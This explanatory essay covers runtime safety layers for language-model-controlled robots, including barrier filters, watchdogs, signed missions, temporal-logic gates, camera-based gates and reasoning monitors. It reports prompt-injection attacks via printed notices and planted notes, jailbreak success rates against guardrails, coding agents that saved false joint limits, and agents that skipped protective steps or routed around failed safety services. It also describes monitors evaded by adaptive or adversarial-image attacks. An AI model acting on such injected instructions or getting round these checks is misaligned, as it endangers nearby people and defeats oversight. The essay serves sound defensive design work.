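The robot slows down smoothly and can always back away. Its deceleration never exceeds 1 m/s², which is gentle enough not to spill the tea. If γ were set too high, the robot would brake too late. At 10 per second, for example, the rule would have no effect until the robot was 0.1 m from the boundary, but the robot needs 0.25 m to stop.

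In two or three dimensions, the nearest safe command often leads around the obstacle. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applied such a filter to a real arm controlled by a VLA, and the arm went around a bottle and finished its task. The filter adjusted whole chunks of movement because correcting each action separately is poorly suited to VLAs. Its formula for single actions includes a slack term that allows some violation of the constraint, so this version doesn't guarantee safety.

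Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. If a person 1.5 m away walks towards the drinks robot at 1.6 m/s, the rule becomes v ≤ 1.0 − 1.6, so the robot has to reverse at 0.6 m/s or faster, which it can't do with a wall behind it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists feasibility among the assumptions behind such filters, along with an accurate state and model. The robot still needs the Simplex switch for cases where the filter can't find a command that satisfies the rule.

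A barrier function also avoids a weakness of checks that evaluate each command separately. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly admits 5% of hazardous commands. If a planner retries after each rejection and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong admission is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten tries, and 92% after 50. Retrying after a rejection is normal behaviour, so this can happen even if the planner isn't malicious.

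Wan and colleagues solve this by working out the whole set of allowed commands before considering any proposal. In the cabinet example, the controller calculates from the scanner reading that speeds up to 0.5 m/s are allowed. If the planner then proposes 0.8 m/s fifty times, the controller is no more likely to allow it. A scanner error can still make the set wrong, but repeated proposals don't add to that risk. This works only if the planner has no other route to the motors, including through a maintenance port.

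### Permission that expires

The controller also has to respond when a signal is missing. A watchdog timer counts down and withdraws permission to move if it reaches zero before a working program resets it. On the drinks robot, the safety controller might renew permission for 100 milliseconds after each scan that shows a clear path. If the scanner's cable breaks or the program hangs, permission expires and the robot begins the safe exit for its current phase, even if no other component detects the fault or sends a stop command.

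The length of the permission counts towards the reaction time, because a fault can occur just after a renewal. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the separation needed, because the robot and the person approach each other at 2.6 m per second. If the permission is too short, ordinary variations in timing will stop the robot when there is no fault. In Nesti and colleagues' experiment with a balancing pendulum, the slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

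The planner must not be able to renew the permission, because a corrupted planner may still run normally and send every renewal on time. Its commands should also carry expiry times. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a robot receives a new action every 20 milliseconds, but the image those actions are based on is already 100 milliseconds old and keeps ageing. They say the robot's software needs timestamps and a way to handle expired results. They also want emergency responses to work locally, so that a lost network connection doesn't disable them.

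### A language model that only helps write requirements

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the language model out of run-time decisions. During design, the model reads ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, and drafts requirements that engineers must then verify. At run time, two small computers detect people with cameras and apply fixed rules. The robot makes a controlled stop if a person is in the inner zone and slows down if a person is in the next zone.

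Over 10,000 cycles, the delay from camera to safety output averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 57.66 milliseconds. Even the longest delay is well within the 0.2 seconds assumed for the drinks robot, although the measurement excludes braking. If the cycles ran one after another, the test would have lasted about six minutes, so a year of operation could produce a longer delay.

The drafted requirement is a good example of why engineers have to check the model's work:

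separation ≥ maximum closing speed × signal delay + braking allowance

The paper suggests an allowance of 1.5 times the braking distance. For the drinks robot, this gives 2.6 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.90 m, less than the 1.57 m calculated above. The formula omits the 0.8 m that the person walks while the robot brakes, and the extra half of the braking distance makes up only about 0.13 m of that. The formula may be adequate for an arm that stops almost instantly, but not for a robot that takes half a second to brake.

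Each computer has its own watchdog and power supply, and each monitors the other's voltage and regular "heartbeat" messages. The system detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a lost heartbeat in 52 milliseconds. It took 2.0 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the designers set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. If only one sensor fails, the second computer provides protection during that delay. But if glare blinds both cameras, a drinks robot with this design would need more than 6 m of separation.

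The run-time rules are deterministic, but the neural network that finds people can make mistakes. The researchers mainly tested this function's speed and fault handling, which gives little evidence of how often it misses someone. They describe the system as a route towards meeting the standard's requirements and don't claim certification.

### What independence requires

Two computers running the same software can fail to detect the same person for the same reason. Sha and colleagues wrote in 1995 that copying software gives no defence against design errors. They recommended meeting the same requirement with different solutions, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers breathing.

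Suppose a robot has two protective channels, and each fails once in every 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the channels fail together once in a million demands. But if 5% of the failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often. Improving either channel's random failure rate won't help much until the designer deals with the shared causes.

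| What to separate | On the drinks robot | What a shared cause could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A laser scanner wired to the safety controller | A misleading camera image deceives both the planner and the stop |
| Power | A separate supply, with wheel brakes that close when power fails | A voltage drop stops the safety program while the motors keep turning |
| Software | A short program on its own processor | A faulty update or overloaded chip disables both controllers |
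| Write access | Speed limits, zones and timers that the planner can't change | The planner saves a false limit and the safety controller obeys it |

Separate sensors matter most when the danger is corrupted reasoning. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter can fail along with the planner, a common-cause failure, if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. The Cruise robotaxi's fallback had this kind of weakness.

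A safety function's dependence on the reasoning can be hard to spot. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a barrier filter that calculates a correction in about 11 milliseconds and sharply reduces collisions with static obstacles. The filter exempts the object the arm is picking up, because the arm has to touch it, and uses the VLA's own attention to identify that object. This design is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but poor for corrupted reasoning, because if corruption shifts the VLA's attention to a resident's glasses, the filter may stop protecting them.

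Write access is easy to overlook because the planner may have a legitimate reason to change settings. The coding agents that saved false joint limits in Sun and Zhang's tests had such access. Nesti and colleagues prevented this kind of interference by giving the safety program and the neural network separate memory, with one-way channels between them. Only the safety program could command the motors, and it had no internet access. It used only laser data, while the camera data went to the untrusted side.

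A single fault could still affect both sides of their rover, because both ran on one chip and the network received its distances from the same laser as the safety program. The safety side also needed two processor cores, and the researchers had to assign each port and device to one side or the other. A second physical computer would remove the shared chip but add weight, cost and another connection that can fail. For a robot that works beside frail people, the second computer is probably worth it.

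Sha's list of what engineers must verify is a good test of the result. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller, which must always run on time and work despite every fault the design allows for. How the simple controller behaves when the planner is working correctly doesn't establish any of these.

### What physical limits cannot detect

One of the harmful requests in RoboRisk was to put a phone into a bowl of water. Suppose the drinks robot does this at 0.1 m/s, with a light grip and nobody within three metres. The robot stays within every limit on speed, force and distance, and the simple controller could stop the arm at any moment, so the switching logic does not intervene and the phone is ruined. Mr Ellis's tea would pass the same checks.

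Better software can't remove this limitation if the sensors stay the same. Wan and colleagues prove that when two scenes require different decisions,

A + B + D ≥ 1

A is the risk of allowing a hazardous action in one scene, B is the chance of blocking a useful action in the other, and D is how well the sensors can tell the scenes apart. A laser scanner might get the same reading from an empty bowl and a bowl of water, which would make D 0. If the robot must lower objects into empty bowls 90% of the time, B is at most 0.1. Then A, the risk of allowing the phone into the water, is at least 0.9, whatever check the robot uses.

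The objection is weaker where engineers can decide in advance how to measure whether an action is dangerous. A sink doesn't move, so the safety controller can store its position and keep the gripper away from it. Engineers can implement the rule against holding a hot drink above a person as a forbidden zone over the chair that applies whenever the gripper carries a load. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review, explains that a safety filter needs the action, the state and the constraints in a form it can evaluate. A bowl that anyone can move meets that condition only if the robot has an independent way to find it.

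Adding object recognition to the protective layer hasn't solved the problem so far. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect unusual objects and scored an average of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score on one of their three datasets was 0.45. The recognition also ran on a workstation because the robot's small computers weren't yet powerful enough. A frontier model would probably do better, but it would bring back the delay, and the same misleading scene could lead to errors in both it and the planner.

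Physical limits can still give a slower check time to work. If the phone starts half a metre above the water, a speed limit of 0.1 m/s leaves five seconds to recognise the mistake, compared with half a second at 1.0 m/s.

Mr Ellis's tea needs a different solution, such as carrying drinks in a compartment with a lock that reads residents' wristbands. The lock would check the wristband against a list that only nurses can edit, and it would stay shut for Mr Ellis regardless of the planner's output. The lock wouldn't help if another resident passed him her tea.

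## Checking plans and actions before they run

Mr Ellis could choke on tea. To catch a plan that takes tea to him, a gate has to compare the plan with facts the laser scanner can't measure, such as who the carer ordered the tea for.

No single gate makes every comparison, so it makes sense to use several and run the cheapest and most predictable ones first:

| Gate | What it compares the plan with | A plan it rejects | A harmful plan it passes |
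|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A schema of allowed fields and actions | "Put down" with no target | Tea for Mr Ellis, neatly formatted |
| Authority | The mission the carer approved | Tea for Mr Ellis when the carer ordered it for Mrs Hall | Tea for Mr Ellis when the carer ordered it by mistake |
| Rules | Written conditions on actions | The gripper opens before the cup is on the table | The cup goes onto a folded blanket that the robot's map lists as a table |
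| Meaning in the scene | The current camera images | The cup goes onto the blanket | A hazard the images don't show, such as a loose table leg |

The form and authority gates can be ordinary programs that always give the same answer for the same input. The rule check can be just as predictable, but a language model may have written the rules. Judging the scene depends on a model throughout.

The form gate, like the schema check in Joy's experiment, costs almost nothing to run.

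### Checking the plan against a signed mission

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103, so the planner changes the destination. A physical safety check approves the new route because it is free of collisions, but nobody with authority ordered the change.

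AuthGuard-R prevents this in four steps:

1. A program turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may draft the mission, but the operator has to confirm it.
2. The operator's key signs the mission, so the gate can detect any later change.
3. The software labels each value in a proposed action with its source, such as the operator, camera, microphone or model.
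4. The gate compares the action with the mission. It rejects the action if a protected value differs or comes from a source that isn't allowed to set it.

A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both approve.

Chepuri and Srivastava exposed two planners to false instructions in 120 trials each. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 trials and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in 86. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. It also blocked 11 hand-built attacks, such as reusing an old mission or transferring one to another robot, and approved all seven legitimate actions in the same test.

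The perfect score is not very surprising, because once the mission names Station 101, rejecting Station 103 only takes a comparison of two values. The harder parts are translating the planner's output correctly and writing the right limits into the mission. In one early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery had to be low, so the gate approved a return it should have rejected. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. They haven't yet tested the system on a robot or in a full simulator, and seven legitimate actions are too few to estimate how often the gate would block real work.

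On the drinks round, a carer might confirm "tea, Mrs Hall, lounge" on a screen before the robot leaves. If the planner later chose Mr Ellis, the gate would reject the plan, whatever had caused the error. But if the carer confirmed the wrong name, the gate wouldn't catch the mistake, so the locked compartment with the nurses' list would still be useful.

### One rule in temporal logic

A signed mission limits what the robot may do. Many hazards depend on when it does it. Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of steps. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including G for "at every step" and F for "at this step or a later one". The rule that the robot must never release a cup unless it rests on a surface becomes

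G(release → supported)

The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. The rule therefore doesn't restrict the robot while it is holding the cup.

| Step | Does the robot release the cup? | Is the cup on a surface? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the lounge | No | No | Yes |
| Lower the cup onto the table | No | Yes | Yes |
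| Open the gripper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the gripper before lowering the cup | Yes | No | No |

To check a plan, a program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the plan's steps. The automaton for this rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" at the first bad release and stays there. The same formula and plan always produce the same verdict.

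A robot that never leaves the counter satisfies this rule and every other rule that only forbids things. To make the gate also reject plans that accomplish nothing, the designer has to add a rule such as F(delivered).

A small mistake in a formula can change the rule. G(supported → release) would make the robot let go whenever the cup rested on something, and G(¬release), where ¬ means "not", would forbid it from ever letting go. Both formulas are well-formed, so an automaton would enforce them as strictly as the correct one.

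### How RoboGuard writes its own formulas

An engineer could write a dozen formulas for a care home but couldn't write one for every object in every room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to write the formulas. An engineer first gives it general rules. The three used in the paper's tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot works, the model reads a map of the rooms and objects nearby, reasons through each rule and writes formulas for that place. The model never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence the formulas directly.

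A second program uses an automaton to check the planner's steps against the formulas. If the plan violates any formula, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them all.

The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Ten phrasings of each and three kinds of environment gave 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack got unsafe plans from an unprotected GPT-4o planner 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 2.5% when the attacker could adapt to RoboGuard's decisions. An attacker who could also inspect its formulas and map succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard allowed all the safe tasks, and on a real wheeled robot it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

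Each check needs one model query of about 4,330 tokens. The model's reasoning is worth the computation. In one set of environments, removing it raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and adding more randomness to the output raised the rate further, to 25.7%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage never approves a plan that breaks the formulas, but the proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (October 2026), Taheri, Taban and colleagues tested RoboGuard on 70 purely harmful instructions and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless steps with a harmful one. RoboGuard let through four harmful plans from the first set and nine from the second, all because of incorrect formulas.

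In one case, the user wanted the robot to leave an oven on with its door open. The model wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), where the exclamation mark means "not". This formula forbade the robot from turning the oven off, when the hazard was turning it on. In another case, the formulas stopped the robot from switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not from unplugging it, and one required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. That requirement is odd because the model that writes the formulas isn't supposed to know what the user asked for. The re-created version of RoboGuard may have differed from the original.

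### Instructions that are only partly harmful

The oven instruction also included a harmless task, putting an oven mitt on the counter. A gate that accepts or rejects the whole instruction must either allow the oven hazard or block the harmless task too. On the 97 longer instructions, RoboGuard and two other defences gave the correct result only 16% to 20% of the time. In a care home, such a gate could stop a robot from bringing Mrs Hall her tea because someone had added an unrelated dangerous errand to the same request.

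Taheri and colleagues propose a system called RuleGraph, which works in stages:

1. It splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole.
2. It builds a safe goal from the legitimate parts and refuses the instruction if none remain.
3. For each relevant safety rule, it writes a separate plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule. A judge checks the plan, and the system revises it for up to seven rounds.
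4. It combines the plans in pairs and checks each result against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies them all.

| Defence | Harmful plans from 70 pure attacks | Harmful plans from 97 longer instructions | Pure attacks handled correctly | Longer instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| One plan with one judge | 3 | 14 | 61 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 9 | 58 | 16 |
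| SafePlan, which screens requests in several steps | 2 | 5 | 66 | 19 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 | 69 | 81 |

RuleGraph thus handled 98.57% of the pure attacks and 83.51% of the longer instructions correctly. When the attacker could see the system's internal decisions, RuleGraph also let nothing harmful through, while RoboGuard let through seven of the 70 pure attacks, up from four. RuleGraph completed all 40 entirely safe instructions. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the graph with a single planning step that handled all the rules at once, two harmful plans got through and correct handling fell to 67.01%. Splitting the instruction and setting a safe goal therefore account for much of the benefit, and the graph adds the rest.

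The graph takes a lot of computation. With eight relevant rules, it can have 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 planning steps, each needing at least one call to write a plan and another to judge it. That many calls may be acceptable before the robot leaves the counter, but not while it holds a cup above someone. The tests also used symbolic descriptions of the scene instead of camera images, so they didn't cover perception errors, and the researchers wrote the 97 longer instructions themselves.

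### Task safety contracts

A plan that passes every check before it runs can still become dangerous while the robot carries it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that addresses this by attaching conditions to each task it approves. SafeGate first has a language model list the hazards of a command, considering the task, the surroundings and the person served. It then matches each hazard to a human-written template that draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. Finally, it applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or defer to a person. If a hazard matches no template, the system defers.

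An authorised command comes with a task safety contract, which contains three kinds of condition. For the drinks robot, they might be:

- Invariant, which must hold at every step: the hot cup is never above a person.
- Guard, which must hold before a particular action: the table carries the cup's weight before the gripper opens.
- Abort condition, which ends the task at once: a person touches the arm.

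SafeGate simulates the plan against the contract before the robot moves and monitors the same conditions during execution. After a violation, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt.

That would be dangerous if the violation happened while the cup was above Mrs Hall, because a monitor that rejects every later action would also stop the arm from retracing its path. The drinks robot needs a narrower halt that takes control away from the planner but still lets the simple controller carry out the safe exit for the current phase.

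In a benchmark of written commands, SafeGate authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones (92.8%). RoboGuard accepted 39 of the unsafe commands. This is consistent with its earlier 2.3%, because the two tests used different hazards and tasks. SafeGate was designed to assess commands, while RoboGuard was designed to check plans against a few general rules. SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It deferred only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt, but GPT-4o also deferred nearly half of the safe commands. Obi and colleagues give only a qualitative account of how the contracts performed on a real robot, so the evidence is much stronger for the gate than for the monitor.

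### Gates that use the camera images

None of the checks so far would recognise a bowl of water in a photograph. LEASH, the system that Zhu and colleagues tested on the RoboRisk benchmark, gives each gate the current camera images along with the robot's state and its last five actions. It has three gates:

- The task gate reviews the request before planning starts. If it rejects the request, the task ends.
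- The action gate reviews each movement or skill before it runs. It might reject carrying a cup over a laptop, after which the planner has to find another route.
- The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, in case the scene has changed since the action gate approved the skill.

Each gate uses a decision model, which answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. The default model is Jev. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, and must exceed 0.5 at the task and action gates and 0.3 at the commit gate. The commit gate is the most lenient, even though it guards the operations that are hardest to undo. A designer should set its threshold from trials on the actual robot, since too low a value lets the robot drop the cup and too high a value keeps the robot from releasing it.

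The planner and all three gates also share a 13-rule safety policy. The table compares each planner with and without the whole package. A safe success means completing a legitimate task safely, refusing a harmful one, or stopping in time when a new hazard appears.

| Planner | Setting | Harm rate without → with LEASH | Safe success without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.23% → 0% | 78.99% → 80.80% |
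| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Physical arm | 15.38% → 0% | 69.23% → 84.62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical arm | 38.46% → 0% | 46.15% → 84.62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical arm | 23.08% → 0% | 53.85% → 84.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical arm | 15.38% → 0% | 61.54% → 84.62% |
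| Grok 4.7 | Physical arm | 76.92% → 38.46% | 23.08% → 53.85% |

These are the best results so far for current models, and harm fell in every row. But the zeros on the physical arm come from only 13 runs per planner. A robot that causes harm in one run out of five would still get through 13 runs without harm about one time in 18. The four planners that caused no harm also failed both tasks with a blade near a person's hand.

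Safe successes include correct refusals, so they don't measure only useful work. Excluding requests that the robot should refuse outright, GPT-6 Astra's safe successes in simulation fell from 141 to 136 of 189 runs with LEASH, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 125 to 130. Both models did worse with LEASH on tasks that required remembering an earlier request.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH also gave the planners the safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues judged it too expensive to test each part separately. Judging by their logs, the planners contributed a lot. Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. For these two planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that the action and commit gates approved were safe, but that figure would also be high if the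 planners rarely proposed anything dangerous.

Planners that ignored the policy benefited less. At least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate with GPT-6 Luna, and 13 with Gemini 4 Argon. In tasks where a hazard appeared partway through, the number of harmful runs with Gemini rose from eight to nine out of 45. Some harm also came from clumsy movement, which a gate can't correct by judging what an action means.

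The gate's delay is small compared with a whole task. A gate call takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds with Jev, whereas it took roughly 12 to 20 seconds with GPT-6 Luna. LEASH raised the mean run time across GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by 1.66%, from 245.21 to 249.28 seconds. A task involves ten or more gate calls, which alone should have added at least 15 seconds, so some runs must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by ending in an early refusal.

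For the drinks robot, the timing of each pause matters more than the average length. A two-second pause is harmless once the cup is on the table, but not while the cup is above Mrs Hall. The action gate should therefore approve the whole reach before the arm extends.

After a rejection, the action and commit gates return control to the planner. Zhu and colleagues chose this because the decision models sometimes reject safe actions and a capable planner can find another way. It is a poor choice when the planner is corrupted, because the planner may ignore LEASH's instruction not to resubmit a rejected action and keep trying until the gate makes a mistake. After three rejections, the drinks robot could have the simple controller carry out the safe exit.

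### When the gate itself fails

A decision model can time out, a network can drop, and an attacker can overload a service. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what software agents do when a protection stops working in *The Detour Is the Danger*. They gave seven language models tasks involving files, uploads and databases. Each task had a required protective step, such as scanning a report before uploading it. They then made the protective service fail, without telling the agents to skip the step.

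The agent performed the sensitive operation without protection in 41 of 249 runs with such a fault and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs it still finished its task, so someone who checked only the result would have missed the problem. The agents also skipped protections in 84 of 251 runs with no fault.

Telling agents that the protection was missing didn't reliably stop them from planning unprotected operations. In a follow-up with four models, agents did so in 68 runs even after receiving verified evidence that it was missing.

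The researchers then enforced the protections at the point where an operation takes effect, so that agents couldn't avoid them by switching to another tool. None of the 576 runs with enforcement lost its protection, compared with 97 of 288 without enforcement. A correctly placed gate should prevent every loss, so the result mainly confirms that the agents found no way around it.

When the protective service failed, blocking alone left legitimate work undone. GPT-4o mini completed nine of 35 tasks with plain blocking, and 21 of 33 when the system also explained how to restore the missing protection. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Ma and colleagues tested only software agents, and most of the models are no longer current. But an embodied agent that writes its own programs could find similar workarounds.

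In a robot, a failed gate must block the path to the motors. A gate that only sends vetoes can't do this, because if it crashes, it sends none and the robot keeps moving. The motion controller should instead require an approval for each action, and that approval should expire in the same way as the safety controller's permission to move. LEASH follows this principle and takes its name from leases, which are temporary permissions that cover only the current task, action or operation.

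A gate that checks actions before they run fails closed if it refuses an action when the check itself breaks or is inconclusive. AuthGuard-R's policy does this for ordinary actions. The gate refuses if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state is out of date, or the checking program hits an error. A gate crash must never result in the robot carrying out the planner's raw output.

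Refusing everything could leave the robot in a dangerous position, so the policy also authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place and calling for help, each under narrow conditions. The conditions matter on the drinks robot, where opening the gripper would free a trapped finger but might drop hot tea. The emergency actions should therefore be the safe exits already defined for each phase. The reported tests of AuthGuard-R cover forged, reused and unauthorised actions but not a crashed gate, so a designer would have to test this part of the policy separately.

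### Whether a gate shares the planner's corruption

If a gate relies on a language model, the input that corrupts the planner might corrupt the gate too. That would be a common-cause failure. The risk depends largely on what the gate reads:

| Gate | Does it read the user's request? | How it learns about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R | Only as the signed mission | Trusted measurements of the robot's state |
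| RoboGuard's formula writer | No | The robot's map |
| RuleGraph's judges | Yes | A symbolic description |
| SafeGate's hazard analysis | Yes | A written description |
| LEASH's gates | Yes | The robot's camera images |

A checker can work even when it runs on the same model as the planner. RuleGraph's planner and judges all ran on GPT-4o, and no harmful plan got through. One likely reason is that each judge had a narrower task than the planner. The judges that checked plans against the rules also never received the planner's explanation, so a persuasive justification couldn't affect their verdicts. RoboGuard's low failure rates likewise suggest that withholding the request from the gate helps.

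In those experiments, the attack was in the request and the scene description was intact. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. If the map lists a folded blanket as a table, the planner will choose it, the formula writer will treat it as a surface, and the automaton will approve the release.

LEASH's gates receive camera images, so a misleading object or sign can reach both them and the planner. RoboRisk's planted notes are a weak test of this, because the planners mostly ignored them even without LEASH. However, GPT-6 Astra's safe successes on the planted-note tasks fell from 36 of 36 to 25 of 36 when Zhu and colleagues replaced Jev with another decision model, OpenAI's Decisions API. No harm occurred, but the drop is worrying because the notes may have made the gate reject legitimate actions, which would let an attacker stall the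 robot. Other causes are possible.

A gate based on a language model can reduce how often dangerous commands reach the controller, but a designer shouldn't count it as an independent safety function. It is more useful if it has its own camera, runs on a different model from the planner and never receives the planner's reasoning. Hard limits belong in gates that don't interpret text. For example, a false note on the tea tray might mislead both the planner and a gate that reads it, but it can't change the name that the carer signed.

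## Detecting corrupted reasoning and restarting safely

The drinks robot needs a monitor as well as gates, to watch its reasoning or behaviour for signs of corruption while it works. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot carries out the safe exit for its current phase. Someone then has to restart the robot, and a careless restart can bring the corruption back.

A monitor can watch different things depending on how the model reasons. Some VLAs go directly from image to movement, and others write a reasoning chain first. A third design reasons in hidden numerical states, which it passes through the same layers several times before moving, and it produces no text that a person could read.

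### How three designs cope with bad images

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared one model of each design on simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 episodes per condition. They added random noise to the camera images. In a separate test, they used full access to the model to calculate worst-case changes to the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

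| Model | How it reasons | Success with clean images | With random noise | With worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No explicit reasoning | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written reasoning chain | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | Hidden numerical states | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA normally repeats its loop 12 times. With 8 or 4 repetitions, the worst-case images disturbed its movements just as much, so the error doesn't seem to grow with each repetition.

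Other results in the paper count against the idea that writing out the reasoning protects a robot. Under random noise, turning off DeepThinkVLA's reasoning changed its success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, and the gap between DeepThinkVLA and OpenVLA-OFT was 3.7 points. Both differences could be due to chance. Under a simpler image attack, OpenVLA-OFT did much better than DeepThinkVLA, at 83.5% to 55.8%.

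The models also differ in size (about 7 billion, 3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), in training, and in how they turn their output into movement. With only one model per design, the experiment can show that a VLA with hidden reasoning may be very fragile, but not that hidden reasoning causes the fragility or that the next such model will share it. Trinh and colleagues accept this limit. A designer should therefore run the noise test on the actual model rather than choose by type. The clearest advantage of a written reasoning chain is that a monitor can read it.

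### Comparing the stated plan with the action

A plan-action monitor extracts details of the intended action from the robot's reasoning chain, such as the object, the direction and whether the gripper should open. It then predicts what the motor commands will do and raises an alarm if the two disagree. For example, if the chain reads "lower the cup onto the table" but the commands would open the gripper 30 cm above the table, the monitor should raise an alarm.

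*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a system that uses this comparison to choose the movement. The VLA proposes several movements for one written plan, and a vision-language model picks the one whose predicted outcome best matches the plan. This helps when the plan is sound but the VLA may carry it out poorly. If the plan is corrupt, the system will still pick the movement that follows it most closely.

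The monitor must therefore also compare the plan with the original instruction. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that mostly does this, although they call it a plan-action probe. Half of its score depends on whether the plan and the instruction name the same object. They measured detection as the chance that the monitor ranks a corrupted run as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection was 0.996 for simple name swaps but fell to 0.493 against an attacker who adapted to the monitor.

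Corrupted camera input could evade the monitor without any adaptation. The monitor scored between 0.46 and 0.69 on noisy or altered images, because a bad image changes the plan and the movement together, so the two still agree.

Trinh and colleagues then added a second signal, measuring how unusual each movement was compared with normal runs. They aimed for alarms in about 8% of clean runs. Under the worst-case image changes, success fell from 49.8% without the combined monitor to 42.2% with it. No weighting of the two signals raised success above the rate without the monitor, and none could have, because the researchers counted every run with an alarm as a failure.

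Task success is the wrong measure for a protective stop. The paper's alarm rates imply that the combined monitor flagged about 40% of the runs that later failed and 15% of those that later succeeded. At those rates it might be a useful early warning on the drinks robot, but it is far too weak for a safety function. It also performed worse when the attacker adapted to the movement signal.

### Correct reasoning and reasoning that controls the action

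Reasoning is correct if it describes the scene accurately and chooses suitable behaviour. It controls the action if changing the reasoning text changes the robot's movement to match. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, a robot's reasoning chain might correctly record that the tea is hot while its arm hands the cup to someone who can't grip it.

Language models without bodies show a similar split. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error partway through a correct written solution and had the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, openly corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the other 45.3%.

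In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting a robot's reasoning improves its behaviour. They trained a value model called TRUST, which uses the camera images and an unfinished reasoning chain to estimate the chance that the finished chain will be correct. When the chance is low, TRUST scores the ten most likely next tokens and shifts the choice towards those more likely to lead to a correct chain. The vision-language-action model (VLA) stays unchanged. A separate AI model judged whether the finished chains were correct.

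TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning chains from 75.9% to 90.0% in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Karnik and colleagues then simulated 888 driving clips. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the 300 clips where the uncorrected model had gone furthest off course. On the other 588, they rose from about 98 to 104, calculated from the published rates. The overall drop wasn't statistically significant.

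Choosing clips because the first run went badly can make any second run look better, but TRUST probably did help here, since picking the best of four uncorrected chains still led to 46 collisions on the same 300 clips. TRUST took about 2.3 seconds per step on a data-centre processor.

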